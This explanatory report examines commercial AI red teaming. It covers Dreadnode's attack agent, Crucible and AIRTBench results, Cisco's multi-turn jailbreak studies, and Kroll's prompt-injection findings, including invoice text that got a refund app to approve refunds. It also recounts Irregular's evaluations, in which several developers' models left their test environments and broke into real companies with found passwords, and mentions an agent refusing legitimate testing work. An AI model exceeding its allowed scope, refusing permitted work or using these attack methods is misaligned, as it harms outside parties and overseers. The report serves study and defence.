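Dheekonda and colleagues write that the three-hour run "directly validates" the claim in their paper's subtitle, *From Weeks to Hours*. The run shows that the agent can carry out hundreds of attacks in an afternoon. But nobody timed human operators on the same 68 goals, so the "weeks" are an estimate from the company's experience. The researchers also say that a full assessment, with every type of attack and harm, would take days.

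A fair comparison would include an operator who uses PyRIT or Promptfoo, since those tools also automate sending and scoring. It would also count the time people spend reviewing findings. At two minutes per finding, checking all 573 would take 19 hours, more than six times as long as the attacks. Checking only the 232 Critical findings would take almost eight hours.

Speed is also only part of the comparison. Dheekonda and colleagues list five limitations:

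- the agent may misread a goal or pick a poor attack;
- automated scorers make mistakes;
- no fixed catalogue covers every possible attack;
- the case study used a small part of the system;
- nobody has formally compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, context-dependent social engineering, new combinations of exploits, and systems that few people have attacked before. He also said that the agent sometimes refuses legitimate work because its underlying model classifies the operator's goal as harmful. Help Net Security reports that the study used a Kimi model for this reason. Operators can see a refusal, but they could miss it if an agent wrote milder attacks on sensitive topics, which would make the target look safer than it was.

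The paper prints some of Llama Scout's harmful replies word for word, including malicious code. Dheekonda confirmed that he had not coordinated with Meta before publication. He also had not checked whether later versions of the model resist the same attacks.

### People and scripts on Crucible

Dheekonda and colleagues cite two earlier Dreadnode studies as evidence for automation. Both use Crucible, the company's free practice site, where players attack AI systems to obtain a hidden string called a flag. Crucible itself checks the flag, so these studies avoid the scoring errors that affect most jailbreak research.

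Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of play up to March 2025, in which 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges involving language models. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones, counting each person's result on each challenge, however many tries it took. Only about 2% of individual attempts obtained a flag.

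Mulla and colleagues counted a result as automated if the player used a script at any point on that challenge. There were 347 such cases, and in 187 of them the player had also worked by hand. They inferred script use from the number, timing and content of the messages, partly using two language models. Claude 3.7 classified 580 sessions as automated and GPT-4o classified 881, so the boundary between automated and manual sessions is uncertain.

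The players also chose whether to automate. Suppose experienced players solve 70% of challenges with or without scripts, and everyone else solves 45%. If only experienced players write scripts, the automated rate is 70%. If they also account for a tenth of the manual results, the manual rate is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 45% = 47.5%. These rates are very close to the published figures, even though scripts make no difference in this example.

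Persistence could have the same effect. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual sessions. Someone who sent three messages out of curiosity and left would count as a manual failure, while a player who wrote a script had probably already decided to keep going.

The choice of challenge may bias the comparison in the other direction. Players have little reason to automate something they can solve in five minutes, so they probably used scripts more often on the hard challenges. Automated approaches did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, which suggests that the mix of challenges does not explain the gap. But some of those comparisons involve very few people, and on one challenge the automated success rate of 50% came from about four.

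Automation probably helps when a flaw is rare or hard to find. In one challenge, a script sent 614 variations of a database request before the chatbot revealed a table it was supposed to hide. Few people would have continued that long by hand. But in another case, a player got the flag in 12 messages by presenting the request as a riddle. To measure how much scripts help on average, researchers would have to randomly assign players to use them or not, and give both groups the same time.

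### Agents on the same challenges

In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents instead of people on 70 challenges from Crucible. They gave 12 models the same descriptions and starter code that human players receive. Each model could write and run Python code for up to 100 steps, and most models had ten runs at every challenge.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 of the 70 challenges (61%) at least once and succeeding in 46.9% of its runs. It succeeded in 62% of runs on prompt injection, but in only 26% on system exploitation, where the agent has to break into the software around a model. Its success rate was 14% on the challenges Dreadnode rated hard. Llama 4 Scout, the target of the 2026 study, solved seven challenges.

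Some failures came from formatting errors unrelated to security. The agents had to put their code between particular tags, and Qwen 32B made syntax errors in 99.6% of its runs. It solved two challenges and might have solved more with a different interface. Formatting doesn't explain every low score, because Llama 3.3 70B avoided such errors in most runs and still solved no challenges.

Dawson and colleagues also claim that agents were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges. People who solved one of these challenges took an average of 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days, while Claude took 8.9 minutes. But Mulla and colleagues measured human solving time from the first attempt to the last, including nights and any weeks away, and the AIRTBench times appear to be measured the same way. The 8.9 minutes covers only Claude's successful run and leaves out the nine that failed. Nobody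 can calculate how much faster the agents were without figures for the hours people worked.

Dreadnode does not appear to have published AIRTBench scores for newer models. The existing results cover models from early 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current agents can do. New scores could be inflated, however, because newer models may have seen solutions in training. Almost all the challenges are public, and Dawson and colleagues released their data.

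### From consulting service to product

CrowdStrike started selling AI red teaming as a service two years before it agreed to buy Dreadnode. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *CrowdStrike launches AI Red Team Services to secure AI systems* (2024), customers could order red-team exercises, penetration tests or narrower assessments, with attack scenarios designed for each application. CrowdStrike combined the service with Falcon, its platform for protecting companies' computers and data.

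On 3 November 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Dreadnode and would offer Dreadnode's technology on Falcon as Automated AI Security Testing. Customers will describe what they want to test, much as they do now. The product will attack models, applications, agents and the servers that connect agents to outside tools. It will also scan models and other components for vulnerabilities and produce reports to help customers decide whether to release a system.

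Exame (2026) reports a price of about $95 million for Dreadnode, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. CrowdStrike did not disclose the price. On the same day it agreed to buy Fiddler AI, which makes software for monitoring agents, for a reported $400 million. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike expected to complete both purchases and release the testing product in the quarter ending 31 January 2027. Exame notes that the announced integrations are plans and not independent evidence that the combination works.

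Other large companies have bought small specialists. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, and the security company Zscaler bought the red-teaming supplier SPLX. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, describes purchases of AI-agent expertise as the main trend of the first half of the year. One of his examples is Akamai's agreement to pay about $205 million for LayerX, which controls how employees use AI in their web browsers. LayerX sells protection rather than testing, but all of these purchases let a large supplier sell more AI security products to its existing customers.

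Customers may find it convenient to buy testing from a company they already use. But CrowdStrike also sells protection against the faults Dreadnode finds, which is a different conflict of interest from OpenAI's.

### Selling both the test and the defence

Dreadnode's findings will go to Falcon Guardian as policy recommendations. Guardian is CrowdStrike's product for detecting and responding to what AI agents do on company devices, according to UA.News' *CrowdStrike to buy two AI startups for nearly $500m*. For instance, if a test showed that a mail assistant obeyed hidden instructions to forward messages, the recommendation might be to block forwarding to outside addresses unless the user approves.

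The customer could then have some protection within hours, while the developers worked on a repair. But the block might become a substitute for the repair. The chatbot in NVISO's Promptfoo test needed a permission check in its own code. An outside filter would have left that fault in place, and anyone who got around the filter could still have exploited it.

A retest could also make the defence look better than it is. Suppose 40 of Dreadnode's 100 attacks succeed, and Guardian is then given rules that block those 40. If the customer reruns the same 100 attacks, none will succeed. As with Promptfoo's saved attacks, the retest also needs new attacks that weren't used to write the rules.

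CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in both results, since an alarming first test helps it sell Guardian and a reassuring retest helps it keep the customer. Nothing suggests it plans to distort either one, but ordinary choices about counting can change a result considerably. In the Llama Scout study, the same 674 attacks had a success rate of 85% or about 60%, depending on the counting method. CrowdStrike intends to sell the monitoring too. RTTNews' *CrowdStrike To Buy Dreadnode, Fiddler AI To Boost AI Trust* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Guardian protects agents while Fiddler "validates they behaved as intended". A customer that bought all three products would depend on one supplier to find the faults, block the attacks and report whether the blocking worked.

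Customers can reduce this dependence without giving up the convenience. They could run a second tool, such as garak, with Guardian off and then on, and ask people outside CrowdStrike to label a sample of the replies. They should also check that Guardian lets ordinary requests through. Dreadnode's platform lets users export their findings, so another firm could check the severity levels.

Customers should also ask what happens to their test records. CrowdStrike says Dreadnode's testing data will strengthen its SafeMind models, but the announcement doesn't specify whether this includes data from customers' tests. As with Promptfoo's default grader, those records could include private data that the target leaked.

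## Cisco: a security company that tests models and releases its own

Cisco, best known for networking equipment, bought the AI security start-up Robust Intelligence in October 2024. It now sells AI testing, publishes the results of attacks on other developers' models, and releases its own language models. Readers can therefore compare its reports on other companies' models with its reports on its own.

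### One purchase, two groups

Robust Intelligence sold software that attacked models automatically, along with a filter it called an AI firewall. According to Cisco, the start-up is at the core of both AI Defense and Foundation AI. AI Defense is a product for securing companies' AI systems, and its AI Validation component runs automated attacks on models. Foundation AI is a group that builds language models for security staff. Techzine's *Cisco launches Foundation AI and introduces open-source security AI model* (2025) reports that the group started in April 2025 under Yaron Singer, a co-founder of Robust Intelligence.

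Cisco's threat researchers, who also work on AI security, publish tests of other developers' models. They used AI Validation, a product Cisco sells, for their 2025 study.

The testers and the model builders have not always been separate. Amy Chang, who led the 2025 study, and Adam Swanda, who contributed to it, also co-wrote the report on Foundation AI's first model. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) lists both as members of Foundation AI. Neither co-wrote the reports on the two later models discussed below, so the groups may have separated since, though author lists are weak evidence of who reports to whom.

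Foundation AI also examines models made by others. Its Cerberus tool analyses models as they arrive on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and sends the results to Cisco's security products, according to Cisco's *Foundation AI*.

### Eight open-weight models

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, November 2025) reports attacks on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers sent each model 1,024 single prompts chosen at random from Cisco's private collection. They also ran multi-turn attacks, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, pursued a harmful goal over five to ten turns on average and adapted to the replies.

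The tests used 96 goals and five strategies: Crescendo (the gradual escalation that PyRIT also offers), role-play, deliberate ambiguity, splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, and rewording a request after a refusal.

| Model | Developer | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% |
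| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% |

On average, single prompts succeeded 13% of the time and multi-turn attacks 64%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, and SiliconANGLE (2026) repeats that range, but the ratios in the table run from 1.7 for Gemma to 8.5 for Phi-4. VentureBeat compares an 87% block rate for single attacks with 8% for persistent ones, but the 87% is the average for all eight models, while the 8% is close to the result for Mistral's model alone. The average block rate for multi-turn attacks was about 36%.

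The increase also doesn't show that conversation itself weakens a model, because a longer exchange gives the attacker more tries. If each try had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of five to ten tries would succeed 50% to 75% of the time, a range that includes the observed 64%. Sending the single prompts repeatedly would have been a fairer baseline, and the researchers list this as future work. The single prompts and the conversations also came from different sets of goals, so one set may have been harder.

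GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored the conversations. Chang and colleagues argue that using one model for both roles made the assessment objective, but the dual role carries the same risk of shared mistakes as in Dreadnode's Llama Scout study. They acknowledge that the results may include false positives and false negatives but report no human check to show how many.

The number of conversations is also unclear. The paper gives a total of 499 "across all models", an average of about 62 each. But a rate of 92.78% requires at least 97 conversations, and the rates for six of the eight models together require at least 717. The rates don't fit 499 conversations per model either. The researchers may have counted several attacks within each conversation, as Cisco did in its next study. Without the true counts, readers can't calculate the margins of error.

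Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to developers' priorities. They credit Gemma's low multi-turn rate to Google's emphasis on safety and infer that Meta and Alibaba put capability first. However, Gemma had the fourth-highest single-turn rate, which fits that explanation poorly. Gemma was also very small, with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) compared with Llama's 70 billion, so it may have been worse at following a complicated conversation or at producing what the attacker wanted. The researchers also propose testing large and small models from the same family, which would help separate the effects of size and safety training.

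### Fifteen closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) extended the work to 15 models that customers can use only through their developers' services: five from Anthropic, four from OpenAI, three from Amazon, two from xAI and one from Google. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn part consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks per model.

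The results were more mixed than in the first study. The table shows nine of the 15 models.

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
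| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 ranked far ahead of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite in the single-turn test but behind it in the multi-turn test. Conley and Chang conclude that neither test can replace the other. That conclusion is better supported than the claim that conversation always makes attacks more effective, since all three Nova models resisted attacks better in the multi-turn test. The choice of prompts may explain part of that result, because Cisco deliberately included single prompts that had often worked before.

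Turning on reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering, halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. Conley and Chang want developers to document how such settings affect safety, because customers may not know which setting a product uses.

Small differences between models are less reliable. For a model with a 13% multi-turn rate, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way if the attacks are independent, and wider if several attacks shared a goal. Eight models had rates between 7.89% and 16.20%, so their exact order is uncertain.

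The second study also gives less detail about its scoring than the first. Conley and Chang took the success and failure labels from an existing Cisco dataset and did not recheck them. They don't specify what scored the replies or how often people reviewed the scores. Because the two studies used different prompts, and possibly different scorers, it is risky to combine them and conclude that closed models are safer than open ones.

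In both studies, the rate depended more on the model than on the strategy. In 2025, any one model's rate varied by at most about 15 percentage points across strategies, while the gap between the best and worst models was at least 56 points for every strategy. In 2026, the average rates for the five strategies ranged from 20% for Crescendo to 30% for role-play, while the gap between models was at least 79 points within each strategy.

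Even so, Conley and Chang recommend publishing results for each strategy with every model release. They also suggest two release gates. One would hold a release for review if the success rate rose by more than three percentage points on any of the three most effective prompt techniques or the three weakest content areas. The other would require manual review if a model's single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 points.

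The three-point limit is probably too strict for small groups of prompts, because Conley and Chang based it on the margin of error for all 2,006 prompts, not for a single technique. If a technique has 100 prompts and a true success rate of 30% against both versions, and each version's results vary independently, the measured rate would rise by more than three points by chance about three times in ten.

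The 15-point rule would flag Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn failure rate, but would pass a model that failed 90% of each test. A limit on each rate would flag that model.

### A bare model and a product

Both studies tested bare models, without the filters or system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) that a finished product might have. The results are useful to someone choosing a model to build on, and they matter for open-weight models because an attacker can download one and run it without any outside filter. But they can't show how often an attack would get through a particular product, or what damage it would do. Chang and colleagues warn that the weaknesses could allow unauthorised access to a company's information, but they did not test a business application containing such information. They recommend testing each application in its intended use,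 and Conley and Chang state that their figures do not describe finished products.

Cisco's own models show how much safeguards can change a test result. Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning is an eight-billion-parameter model that Foundation AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 for work such as analysing threats and software vulnerabilities. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it with 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*.

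| Set-up | Requests handled safely | Failures out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 54.25% | 183 |
| System prompt | 93.00% | 28 |
| System prompt and Llama Guard | 98.25% | 7 |

Llama Guard is a free Meta model that checks inputs and outputs for harmful content. With both safeguards, the failure rate fell from about 46% to less than 2% on the same underlying model. A study of the model alone would have reported only the 46%. The test used single requests from a fixed list, so the safeguards might work less well against an attacker who adapts.

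### How Cisco tests its own models

Foundation AI has a reason not to make its models refuse too much. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) argue that the strict safeguards on commercial models limit their usefulness for security work. An analyst may need to discuss how a piece of malware works, and a cautious model might refuse. Foundation AI's own model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, is a chat assistant for security work.

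Cisco gave its model no dedicated safety training beyond the basic training that teaches it to follow instructions, and did not specifically train it to resist jailbreaks or prompt injection. Cisco warns that the model may produce toxic, biased or false content, and strongly recommends using filters or another model to moderate it. On 400 HarmBench requests, the model refused or responded safely 92% of the time, which rose to 99% with Llama Guard.

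The model comes with a system prompt, which users can change or remove. Weerawardhena and colleagues found in internal tests that the prompt improved safety, but they give no figures. Yang and colleagues later found that a similar prompt prevented 155 of the 183 failures on the reasoning model. Publishing the result without the prompt is helpful because anyone who downloads the model can run it that way.

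Yang and colleagues' comparison with Meta's model is less helpful. They report that Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct passed 95% of the tests, compared with 62.75% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But the Cisco model had its system prompt, and they don't mention one for Llama. Without a system prompt, Cisco's reasoning model scored 54.25%, lower than Llama. They also don't explain why the Cisco Instruct model's score rose from 92% in the earlier report to 95%. The difference of 12 requests could come from random variation, a changed set-up or a different version.

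The safety sections of both reports are also much less detailed than Cisco's studies of other developers' models.

| | Eight open-weight models | 15 closed models | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts per model | 1,024 | 2,006 | 400 |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Results by type of attack or harm | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Margins of error | No | Yes | No |
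| Scorer | GPT-3.5 Turbo for conversations | Not named | Not named |
| Results with added safeguards | No | No | Yes |

The most serious omission is multi-turn attacks. Yang and colleagues published their report in January 2026, two months after Cisco's threat researchers had called these attacks the main way that models fail. In May, Conley and Chang criticised HarmBench by name because it uses only single-turn tests. Yet HarmBench is the only safety test in the Foundation-Sec reports' safety sections. Those sections include no results from AI Validation, although Cisco sells it for safety testing.

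The two safety sections also include no test of prompt injection, which matters more now that Cisco uses one of the models in a product. Cisco's *Foundation-sec-8B-Reasoning* describes Cisco Identity Intelligence, which helps companies monitor user accounts, as the company's first product with a customer-facing feature that runs entirely on a Cisco-built model. The feature uses Foundation-Sec-1.1-8B-Instruct, which Cisco says helps explain unusual account activity. If the model reads account names or log entries that an outsider can write, an attacker could try to hide instructions in them. The HarmBench results don't show whether such an attack would work, and the safety sections don't mention version 1.1.

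The reports also don't explain the release decision. Weerawardhena and colleagues thank Alie Fordyce for leading the development of a "safe model release strategy", but their safety section doesn't describe the strategy. Neither safety section states who approved the release, what result would have delayed it, or whether anyone outside Foundation AI repeated the tests.

Cisco gives failure rates, but its safety sections don't describe a person attacking the models and adapting to their replies. Microsoft, which also sells security software, named the risks its red team helped find in Copilot Cowork but gave no failure rates. A customer would need both failure rates and an account of human red-teaming to judge how well a product had been tested.

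### Cisco's interest in the results

Like CrowdStrike, Cisco sells both testing and protection, so it benefits when its researchers find faults in other developers' models. Chang and colleagues say their findings are meant to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions". They recommend guardrails from outside suppliers, continuous monitoring and regular red teaming, all of which help Cisco sell AI Defense. For its own Foundation-Sec models, however, Cisco tested and recommended Meta's free filter.

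This interest doesn't make the results wrong. The general finding that single-turn scores can miss weaknesses is plausible, and Cisco's second study included results that complicate its first. But the single-turn prompts came from a private collection, the scoring is hard to check, and Cisco chose how to present the figures. An outside researcher would need at least a sample of the prompts and replies to estimate how often the scorer was wrong.

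Neither study includes a response from the makers of the models Cisco tested, though the 2025 paper quotes some of their documentation. Meta describes developers as being "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", and Mistral warns that its model has no moderation mechanisms. Both companies could reasonably answer that Cisco tested a component they expect customers to protect. Cisco could say the same about Foundation-Sec, whose builders also tell users to add safeguards. Running the same multi-turn attacks on Foundation-Sec, with and without those safeguards, would allow a fair comparison between Cisco's models and the ones it criticises.

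## Kroll and Irregular: outside firms hired to test

Cisco chose which models to attack and published the results itself. A firm hired to test a client's product can get more access, but the client usually has a say in what becomes public. Kroll, a risk consultancy, tests AI applications for businesses such as shops and pharmacies. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023, according to the Israeli news site CTech. The firm tests unreleased models for the largest AI developers. In 2026, models from four of those developers broke into real companies during Irregular's tests.

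### A refund app under test

Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes work for five clients. One, a retailer, had an app that handled refunds. Customers uploaded a picture of a receipt or invoice, and the app used AI to check that the purchase was on record. If everything matched, the app issued the refund automatically; otherwise it sent the request to a person. Kroll's testers laid text over the image of an invoice and got the app to approve a refund instead of sending the request for review. Microsoft's red team had used much the same trick on a model that reads images.

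Kroll describes what it found but not the terms it agreed with the retailer. A commercial test of such an app would normally start with a written scope that covers the app and the model behind it. The scope would probably exclude the payment processor, because a retailer can't authorise an attack on another company's systems. The two sides would also agree on how much access the testers get. Testers with only a customer account see what a dishonest customer would see. If they also get the model's instructions and the app's code, they can find more in the same number of days, but the test is less like a real attack.

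The rules of the engagement cover what happens once an attack works. For the refund app, they might limit the testers to invented orders, name someone to phone if real customer data appears, and require testing to stop if the app slows down for paying customers.

Kroll uses its own language models to write attacks on its clients' models, and stresses that such tools need expert oversight. TrustedSec, another security firm, promises mainly manual work in its service description, *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment*. A tool could try hundreds of wordings on an invoice overnight, but a person might be more likely to wonder whether the same receipt can be used twice.

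The test report should list each finding with its evidence and the steps to reproduce it. TrustedSec also recommends fixes for root causes, which it considers more useful in the long run than fixing single faults. If the retailer blocked only the exact text that Kroll put on the invoice, different wording might still work. If the root cause is that the model can release money without another check, the application's code should compare the order number and amount with the purchase record and send any mismatch to a person, regardless of the model's output. A retest would then use the original image and several new ones. Kroll doesn't report a retest for any of the five clients.

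### What Kroll found, and in whose products

| Client's system | What Kroll reports | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurance guide | The app went beyond its purpose, and testers could get malicious code into the guidance it produced | Theft of health data |
| Online pharmacy's question service | Testers got past a filter and made the service give inaccurate drug information | Harm to users, legal claims |
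| Retailer's refund app | Text on an invoice image led to immediate approval | Financial loss |
| Telephone support line | The AI agent could see customers' transactions and reset passwords | A stranger takes over an account |
| Another retailer's chatbot, not yet live | Kroll was still helping to test its safeguards | Off-topic or wrong answers |

Kroll reports successful attacks on only the first three systems. For the telephone line, it explains what a prompt injection could expose but doesn't report one that worked. It also found that the design suited the client's risk tolerance, because the agent asked callers the same security questions that human staff had asked for years.

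Prompt injection is the only fault that Kroll describes as frequent across its AI tests, though Kroll gives no percentage. Kroll considers it most serious when an attacker can combine it with another weakness or with an important function of the application, such as paying refunds.

Kroll says it completed more than 100 assessments "with GenAI components" in 2025 and has more than 30 consultants for this work. The quoted phrase could include an ordinary test of a website with a chatbot on one page. The figures average about three assessments per consultant, so unless several people worked on each one, many of the consultants probably spent much of the year on something else.

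Even an exact percentage would describe only Kroll's clients. Suppose half of all AI applications have a serious fault, and companies with such a fault are three times as likely to hire a tester, perhaps because something has already gone wrong. The tester would then find a serious fault in 75% of the applications it saw. Faults could also be less common among clients than elsewhere, since a company that pays for a test may have been more careful from the start. Kroll then chose five clients from more than 100 assessments for an article that promotes its service. The cases are good evidence that these faults occur in commercial products, but not of how common they are.

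### What buyers can check, and what stays private

Kroll uses the OWASP Top 10 as a baseline and says it goes further. TrustedSec also draws on the list, along with NIST AI 600-1, guidance on generative AI from the US standards institute. When a supplier refers to the Top 10, the buyer learns which faults it tests for, but not how well it tests for them.

A buyer could learn more from a sample report with the previous client's details removed. The buyer could also ask who will do the work, whether the price includes a retest, and how people check the automated results. The last question matters because, in NVISO's walkthrough of Promptfoo, the grader caught only one of the two failures. If the test involves an AI agent that can attack systems by itself, the buyer should also ask how the supplier will keep the agent within the agreed scope.

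The public learns much less than the buyer. Kroll doesn't name the five clients or report whether they repaired the faults. Clients have good reason to keep a report secret before the repair, because attackers could follow its steps to reproduce an attack. After that, secrecy mainly protects the client's reputation. Someone who used the pharmacy's service while it was vulnerable couldn't learn this from Kroll's account.

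Secrecy can also prevent other companies from learning that they share a fault. An outside developer built the second retailer's chatbot and may have sold similar ones to other shops. If Kroll found a serious weakness in it, those shops would depend on the developer or the retailer to tell them.

### When the model under test is the attacker

Kroll's testers attack the client's application, whereas in the Irregular tests that went wrong, the client's model did the attacking and the testers measured how far it got. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (August 2026) describes one scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee get into the database of a fictional company with a simulated network. Developers run such tests before release to find out whether a model could carry out a real cyberattack, and they often turn off the safeguards that would block one.

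The models were supposed to stay inside the simulation, and their prompts told them they had no internet access. But the test machines were connected to the internet, and the name of one fictional company matched a real domain. Some models searched for their target online and broke into real systems, mostly by basic methods such as using weak or publicly posted passwords.

Anthropic disclosed three breaches on 30 July, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular as the partner whose test environment was involved each time. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it.

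OpenAI disclosed a similar case on 4 August, in which its model attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. OpenAI (2026) treats this case as separate from the July breach of Hugging Face, in which its models did escape from a closed environment. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, wrongly links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach.

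Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August, according to a CNN report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered another company's internal environment.

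Google followed in September, confirming that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said that the model had guessed or found login details and treated the sites as part of the test, and that it stopped in all three cases. Two of Anthropic's breaches date from January and April, although TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* suggests that Google's may have been the earliest.

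Irregular maintains that all of these disclosures concern the same issue, and wrote in August that it came from "a single evaluation scenario". This appears to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that several incidents can have the same root cause without being one incident.

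Excluding Anthropic's January case, the developers described eight break-ins, three each for Anthropic and Google and one each for OpenAI and Meta. Irregular says that models from several developers attacked the domain with the shared name, so some of the disclosures may concern the same company.

### Who set the scope and controlled the network

Anthropic and Irregular both helped define the scope. Irregular built the scenarios and chose the fictional names, while Anthropic describes the prompt as its own. The prompt put no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information it had to retrieve. Irregular writes that the instructions for the scenario with the shared name included the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Both accounts can be true, because telling a model where to look doesn't forbid it from looking elsewhere.

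Irregular says it usually checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but missed this one because the domain was not widely known. It now plans to check names again before each run, since someone can register a matching domain after the scenario is written.

The name would have done no harm on a closed network. The test environment belonged to Irregular, and Anthropic attributes its open connection to both a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. A misconfiguration means both companies wanted the network closed and someone set it up wrongly, while a misunderstanding could mean Irregular's staff thought this test should have internet access, as some tests do.

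Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, gave both explanations in November in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said there was a misunderstanding and that the isolation controls were not set up as intended for those tests. He also blamed time pressure. Bloomberg notes that he has disclosed few technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether the mistake was in the settings or in the agreement about them.

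Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. It doesn't say who set those deadlines. If the developers set them to suit their release schedules, they share some responsibility for the rush.

Some of the tests were also flawed because Claude had trouble completing or quitting them. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude attacked outsiders after it had trouble reaching the fictional target inside the simulation. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. A persistent model that can't finish or leave an exercise may be more likely to try something its testers didn't expect.

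### Who watched the runs

The January breach went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Irregular had access to its own logs and didn't notice the breach either.

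Irregular's explanation is that a hacking test fills the logs with hacking, so ordinary monitoring software flags almost everything. The breaches were also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and usually after hundreds of steps. But at a rate of one in 10,000, a client that ordered 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of at least one breach.

The difficulty of recognising a hostile command is only part of the problem. A test without internet access should have no outside traffic except its connection to the model, so an alarm on any other outside traffic would work without anyone having to judge whether the model was behaving badly. Justin Elze, TrustedSec's chief technology officer, told The Record that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling the service. His company also sells AI testing, but the criticism seems fair.

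Britain's AI Security Institute caught a similar problem much faster. It had deliberately given models internet access in a test that began on 25 July, and some of them acted outside the permitted network. Three days later, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. The institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour.

### Who found the breaches and who disclosed them

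Anthropic found its first three incidents only because OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. It began the search and stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it told Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

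Irregular, by its own account, notified the other developers in late July. The table shows how each case became public.

| Developer | How it learned | Who told the affected companies | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review | Anthropic | Anthropic's posts of 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | OpenAI doesn't specify | OpenAI's post of 4 August |
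| Meta | Irregular told it in late July | Not stated by Meta | Press report, which Meta confirmed |
| Google | Irregular told it in late July | Google says it made sure they knew | Press report, which Google confirmed in September |

Irregular also writes that it made sure the affected parties were notified. Fortune (2026) credits The Information with breaking the Meta story, and Antena 3 credits the Wall Street Journal with the Google one. According to Antena 3, Google saw no need for a public statement because the model had done no damage. That reasoning is debatable, because an outsider using someone else's password is a security incident even if they change nothing.

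In August, an Irregular spokesperson declined to tell The Record whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). By Irregular's later account, it had already told Google. Irregular also claimed that its August post followed public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google's case didn't become public for another month.

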